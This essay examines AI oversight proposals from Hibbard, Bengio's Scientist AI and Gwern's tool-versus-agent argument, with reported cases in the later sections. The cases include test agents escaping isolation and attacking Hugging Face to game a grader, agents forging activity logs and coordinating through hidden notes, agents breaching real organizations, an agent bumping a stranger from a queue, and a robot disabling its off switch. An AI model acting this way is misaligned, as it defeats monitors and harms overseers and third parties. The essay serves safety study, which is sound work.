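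A defender of the proposal also argued that an agent chooses its outputs to reach an outcome, and so changes them when people plan to respond differently. An honest predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, except when a forecast is self-fulfilling. A critic accepted the point but asked whether such a predictor could still steer the world if people used it in the most obvious way, for example by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing whatever it recommended. That probably depends on the question. Whether some code will make the robot fall over is a purely factual question, but which code is best depends on a goal, and that goal comes from the person asking.

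## What happens when people put the observer's model to use?

Hibbard's observer stops once it has delivered its report, but nobody would build it without intending to use the report. He proposed giving the model to an acting agent as a source of human values, and using it as a simulated world in which designers could test other agents. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to check the actions that other systems propose. Each of these uses reintroduces a system that chooses actions, and the proof that the observer will only report doesn't cover that system.

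### Asking modelled people to rate the future

The environment model contains some representation of what each person values. Nobody knows how to find it, but the acting agent doesn't need to. The record includes people's conversations with surrogates, so the model can predict how a particular person would answer a question. The agent runs the model forward to a possible future and asks the modelled person to rate their recent life on a scale from 0 to 1.

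The model is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The agent averages them, weighting each by its probability and ignoring runs in which no answer comes in time. Suppose a modelled nurse answers 0.8 with probability 0.3, answers 0.5 with probability 0.6, and otherwise says nothing. Her rating is

(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.6

Parents answer on behalf of young children. The agent's utility function is then the average rating across everyone on a list its designers drew up. The fixed scale limits how much any one person can affect the average, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote". He prefers ratings to a written statement of values because the modelled nurse judges many particular futures, most of which she would never have thought to mention.

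If the ratings come from people as they will be in the future, the agent can raise its score by changing the people. Suppose it is choosing between two plans, with these average ratings:

| Plan | Rated by people in that future | Rated by people today |
|---|---|---|
| Improve health care and shorten working hours | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Improve nothing, but operate on everyone's brain to make them content | 1.0 | 0.1 |

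An agent that used future ratings would choose the surgery. Hibbard had made a version of this mistake in 2001, when he proposed that machines learn from signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He later pointed out that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness.

Hibbard's remedy is to use people's present values. He replaces u(future values, future life) in the utility function with u(present values, future life). This requires two copies of the model, one stopped at the present and one run forward. The agent passes pictures and sounds from the future copy to the modelled person in the present copy, who looks around briefly and then gives a rating. Operating on people later can't raise the score, because the raters belong to the past, as the observer's record does. Hibbard also limits the list of people to those who exist at present, because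 the agent could otherwise raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

Fixed values go out of date, however. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the agent must regularly relearn what people value. Each update then includes any influence the agent has had on people's values since the last one. The agent doesn't plan this influence, since it always plans with its current values, but its actions will still affect what people come to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that every one either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too cautious. Hibbard's choice between old and updated values seems to be an example of this dilemma.

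When the agent uses ratings that people give at a later date, it also matters how it counts those who have died. Suppose two people give ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. If the agent left out the dead, the death of the less contented person would raise the average to 0.9. Hibbard counts a dead person's rating as zero, so the average would instead fall to 0.45.

He also considered the philosopher John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, which would have the agent maximize the lowest rating. One inconsolable person could then stop it from helping anyone else. As a compromise, he passed each rating through a curve that rises more steeply at the low end. With the curve (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about twice as much as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9.

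Hibbard concedes that he can't prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. His main reassurance is that every sane person would rate human extinction close to zero, so the agent won't cause it as a side effect of another plan. This argument works for outcomes that the model predicts correctly and nearly everyone hates, but it is weaker for harm to a minority. If a plan raises the ratings of 90% of people from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the rest from 0.5 to 0, the average rises to 0.54, and the plan still scores higher with the curve above. The agent will reject it only if the majority care enough about the others to rate that future lower.

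### What behaviour leaves open

Even a perfect model of what people do may not determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. People plan imperfectly, so a learner has to infer both at once. Suppose a surrogate suggests a better job to the nurse and she doesn't apply:

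| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay with her patients | Sensibly |
| The better job | Badly, because she keeps putting off the application |
| To do exactly what she does at every moment | By taking whatever is most rewarding right now |
| Nothing | By fixed habits, whatever the rewards |
| To leave her patients | By always doing the opposite of what would be sensible |

With the details filled in, each explanation can fit everything she ever does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. More observation won't help, because they assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a learner then does on her behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

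A preference for short explanations, such as the one built into Hibbard's learning rule, does not solve the problem, because the third and fourth explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour and so are among the shortest available. The last is the first with two minus signs added, one in front of the wants and one in front of the planner, so it is almost exactly as long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, arguing that it has to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

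Hibbard's acting agent gets past this obstacle by asking the modelled nurse to rate futures and treating her ratings as what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which observation alone can't supply. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Hibbard's assumption is a reasonable starting point, but people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order. People can also give unreliable accounts of their own choices, like the men who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. Hibbard notes that the modelled person only looks at a future and doesn't live in it. An agent could ask each question in several ways and treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty, which would give it some reason to check with real people before acting.

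### Testing an agent in a simulated world

Hibbard's "decision support system" uses the same model without letting the agent act on the real world. Designers put a proposed agent into a world simulated by the model. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the model draws an observation according to its probabilities. The system runs the simulation to a fixed end date many times to get a range of outcomes. Designers explore the results on a display that combines Google Earth with Vis5D, a program Hibbard had helped develop for exploring weather simulations. They can compare runs side by side and calculate statistics on people's wealth or health.

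These simulations show the world the agent would try to bring about, so they can reveal a badly chosen goal, but they are not meant as accurate forecasts. If designers told an agent to maximize a company's profits, they might see everyone else in the simulation getting poorer. The test is much less likely to reveal errors in the model, because the same learning rule produces both the agent's expectations and the simulated world from the same record. If the model wrongly treats a chemical as harmless, the agent may spread it everywhere and the simulated people will stay healthy.

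The tested agent might work out that it is in a simulation and that people will look at the results. If its goals concerned the real world, it could try to manipulate those people into changing real events, so Hibbard defines the agent's goals entirely within the simulation. The agent could still try to bribe a user to change the simulation in its favour, so its utility stops at the end date and nobody looks at the results until the run is over. The same rule applies to a batch of simultaneous runs, because a user who watched them could carry messages between them.

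As the end date approaches, it distorts the agent's behaviour. An agent with three years left has no reason to start a bridge that takes five years to build. Hibbard advises setting the date well beyond the period that designers care about. Even then, designers are testing an agent whose goals stop at a certain date to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals have no end date.

He could see no reason why an agent in one run would try to affect a later one, but he didn't consider the matter fully resolved. One remaining problem is that designers will look at the results, change the design and run it again. Over many rounds, even if no agent plans it, designers will tend to keep designs whose futures look good on the display, including any whose harms don't show up there.

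### When test agents reach the real world

Tests of real agents in 2026 show how important it is to isolate a test from the outside world. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without the exploit. The grader only checked whether the code was correct, but the agents believed it would inspect their activity records and reject the answers. They broke out through the service that installed software packages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate.

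Hibbard had said that an agent with goals inside a simulation would have no motive to act in the real world, except as a means to those goals. The attack on Hugging Face fits that exception. The agents also left notes in the package service for agents in other test sessions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. Hibbard's argument that an agent in one run has no reason to affect another run applies to agents that exactly maximize a stated utility function, and these agents did not. But designers who test trained agents can't rely on the agents' goals ending when the test does.

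In another case, a tester told agents using Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the machines online, and the agents broke into the systems of three real organizations. According to Lu and Bengio, an older model continued after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. Hibbard's simulated world would be easier to isolate, since it contains only a model and needs no network, but it would require a far better model of society than any that exists.

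### Predictors as guardrails

A predictor can also check the actions of an agent already at work. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to open a new weakness. Ordinary software compares these estimates with limits that people have set, then allows the action, asks for more checks, refers it to a person or switches to a safer option.

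The main advantage is that the agent doesn't judge its own plan. An agent trained on rewards may have a reason to describe a risky action as safe, whereas Scientist AI's predictor is intended to have no stake in the outcome. A predictor can also look further ahead than a filter that examines only the next step. *SafePred* (2026) tested this by using language models to predict the results of actions taken by agents that operate computers. It found that its guardrail recognized long-term risks better than guardrails that only react. The guardrail's failures came from weak reasoning and gaps in the written safety policy.

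*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety, and that the benefit varied between models and environments. The guardrails also made agents much more expensive to run and could reduce the number of tasks they completed. Neither paper tested the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, so their results mainly show what guardrails made from current language models can do.

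Safety and usefulness conflict here, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. An agent that needs 200 harmless steps to finish a job has only a 2% chance of finishing without a false alarm, so its owner will be tempted to loosen the limits.

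Retries also make it more likely that a harmful plan gets through. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 100, and an agent submits 100 different versions of a harmful plan, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Any program that keeps revising a plan until the guardrail accepts it is also searching for the guardrail's mistakes, even if the agent doesn't intend this. The surrounding software should therefore limit retries or treat repeated refusals as a warning.

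The designers of that software also have to choose a safe fallback for each job. An agent that stops halfway through a software update may do more damage than one that continues, so designers can't always rely on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They also have to decide what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio retell a news report about a man who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail that looked for injuries or financial loss would have allowed this, but an ordinary permission check in the booking system would have stopped it.

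A guardrail also needs an accurate record of what the agent does. The ExploitGym agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that received such a record could correctly predict the effects of a command the agent had not run. The software that carries out actions should therefore send the predictor a record of them that does not rely on the agent's own description.

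### Will users turn observers into agents?

Someone who has a good predictor may still prefer a system that does the job itself. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents over "tool AIs", which only give information, because agents are more useful and learn better.

The economic argument starts with the time a person takes to approve each action. If that is half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. As the software improves, the person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. Gwern also points out that people want to be at their destination rather than to have good directions to it.

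Gwern's essay argues that a system needs less data to learn if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to work, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random doses takes roughly 1,000 trials, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten. The essay also cites AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict human moves in the game of Go and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

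*Tools want to become agents* adds that the pressure could come from the tool's own advice. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A predictor that only estimates the chance that a given plan will work doesn't give this advice, but a user who compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate may well still choose to let the AI act.

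Language models learned to do a great deal from a fixed body of text, which suggests that a predictor can become very capable without acting. But developers then trained almost all of them on rewards, which suggests that users wanted more than prediction.

The economic argument has better support. *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 highly agentic products already in wide use. However, the shift to agents is not complete. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which about half of large companies' agent projects were still trials and people checked 69% of agents' decisions. The survey is weak evidence, since Dynatrace sells software for monitoring such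 systems and the 69% figure doesn't show how carefully people checked. But it does suggest that many companies are still willing to have people check agents' decisions.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people will want agents, and propose keeping the agency in separate code, the Scaffold, where people can inspect it. This answers much of the economic argument, because humans are the slow part in Gwern's examples, and a scaffold can consult a predictor without waiting for a human. It also answers part of the argument about learning, because the scaffold could choose experiments and builders could add the results to the data for the next training run. The system would then learn from its own actions, but only as often as its builders retrained it.

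Readable code isn't necessarily safe, though. Suppose the coffee robot has a perfectly honest predictor and a short program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to lead to coffee, calculates their values and carries out the best one. The calculation is the same as before, so the program disables the off switch first, although someone reading the code would find no mention of the switch. The guardrail would block the action only if designers had listed the loss of human control as a harm, as Bengio and colleagues do in one of their examples.

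Simple programs are also poor planners. On a hard task, most of the skill lies in thinking of good actions to try, and developers would probably use a trained model to suggest them. People could then read the rules for accepting a plan but not the process that produced it. The proposal to separate agency from prediction therefore works best where people can list the few possible actions, as in choosing between approved medical treatments. It offers much less protection for an agent that writes and runs its own software.

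### Who holds the model?

An accurate model of people is useful to anyone who wants to influence them. A political campaign could ask which of 10,000 messages would be most likely to keep a particular voter at home, and an honest predictor would answer correctly. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. Their guardrail could block the question. Putting the safety rules in separate code makes them easier to inspect, but it also lets anyone who obtains the predictor run it without them.

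Gwern's essay quotes a warning from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that an oracle could work as intended and still give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. Hibbard likewise thought the greatest risk in his decision support system came from its users. The tested agent wouldn't need to bribe them, because they could see for themselves what it would do for them in the real world.

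The acting agent is similarly easy to misuse, because its utility function is an average and its owners can change the weights. Hibbard describes a version in which each person's weight depends on how many shares they own. Suppose a plan would raise one owner's rating from 0.5 to 0.9 and lower 999 other people's ratings from 0.5 to 0.4. With equal weights, the average falls by about 0.1, so the agent rejects the plan. If only the owner's rating counts, the score rises by 0.4, so the agent carries out the plan. The observer's report is the same in both cases. An agent with one owner would also have a reason to keep watching everyone else, because knowing more about them would help it serve that owner.

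A rule could bar private systems from any action that lowers anyone's rating too far, but Hibbard doubts that anybody could enforce such limits on many competing systems. He also expects companies or countries that are close to building very powerful AI to be tempted to cut corners. A single shared system would avoid the competition but would hold absolute power over humanity, and he calls the choice "a real dilemma". He recommends that law and public opinion treat the people who design and manage such systems as representatives of everyone, and that these people publish their test results. Outsiders could fairly easily check whether the weights were equal if they had the right to look. Checking the model would be much harder, and publishing it for everyone to check would also make it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.
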